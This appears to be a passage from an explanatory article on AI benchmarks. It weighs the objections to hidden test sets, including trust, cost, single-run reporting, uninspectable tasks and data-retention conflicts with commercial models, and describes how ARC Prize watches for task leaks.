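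*Beyond Static Leaderboards* is a position paper with no new experiments. It cites stronger evidence from a study of general-purpose agents, in which rank correlations between six benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Its planned study has not yet shown whether using the new score would lead to better choices of agents than using a plain average.

### Objections to hidden tests

Hidden tests require trust in whoever holds the tasks. This was the main difficulty with the secret methodology of 2011, because its proposers doubted that anyone could guard test environments for years. ARC-AGI-1 used the same 100 hidden tasks in four contests from 2020 to 2024, although each of the thousands of scores given out could leak a little information about them. ARC Prize also accepts donations from AI companies, which gives outsiders a reason to worry about favouritism. It says that it discloses its donors,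 gives sponsors no privileged access to hidden tasks, and publishes results within 30 days of either a model's release or the evaluation, depending on the case. An academic panel reviews its methods but not each result.

Another objection is cost, because the organization holding the hidden tasks has to pay for runs that developers would otherwise pay for. A full evaluation on ARC-AGI-3 can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a typical person. This limit changes scores very little, since a level completed that slowly would earn at most about 4 percent. ARC Prize also saves money by publishing the result of a single run, which is a more serious problem because readers cannot see how much the score would vary if the same model took the test again.

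Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks for mistakes, whereas engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its tests. Even simple facts, such as which set of tasks is harder, are difficult to check. ARC-AGI-3's designers wrote in March 2026 that the private games were significantly harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's current policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. ARC Prize can partly answer this objection with its human trials, in which ten members of the public attempted each game. Organisers can also release tasks after use so that others can find errors, as the organisers of the AssetOpsBench contest did.

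The last objection is that strict secrecy can leave an important commercial model without a score. Testing such a model requires sending the tasks to the company that runs it, and ARC Prize relies on companies' agreements to delete them. The newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to accept that it would keep prompts for 30 days.

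Keeping tasks hidden can also change the system being tested. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver that scored 76.1 percent on public tasks and 72.9 percent on semi-private ones. In the official run, OpenAI's no-retention mode prevented the solver from calling tools, and technical failures forced many retries. Either could have lowered the score, but so could chance, because a score near 73 percent on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points.

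ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing public and semi-private scores over time. If the public tasks are more exposed, a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked too. The gap also shrinks when models solve nearly everything in both sets, so this check becomes less informative as scores approach 100 percent. Replacing the tasks is then safer, though it means starting a new series of scores.
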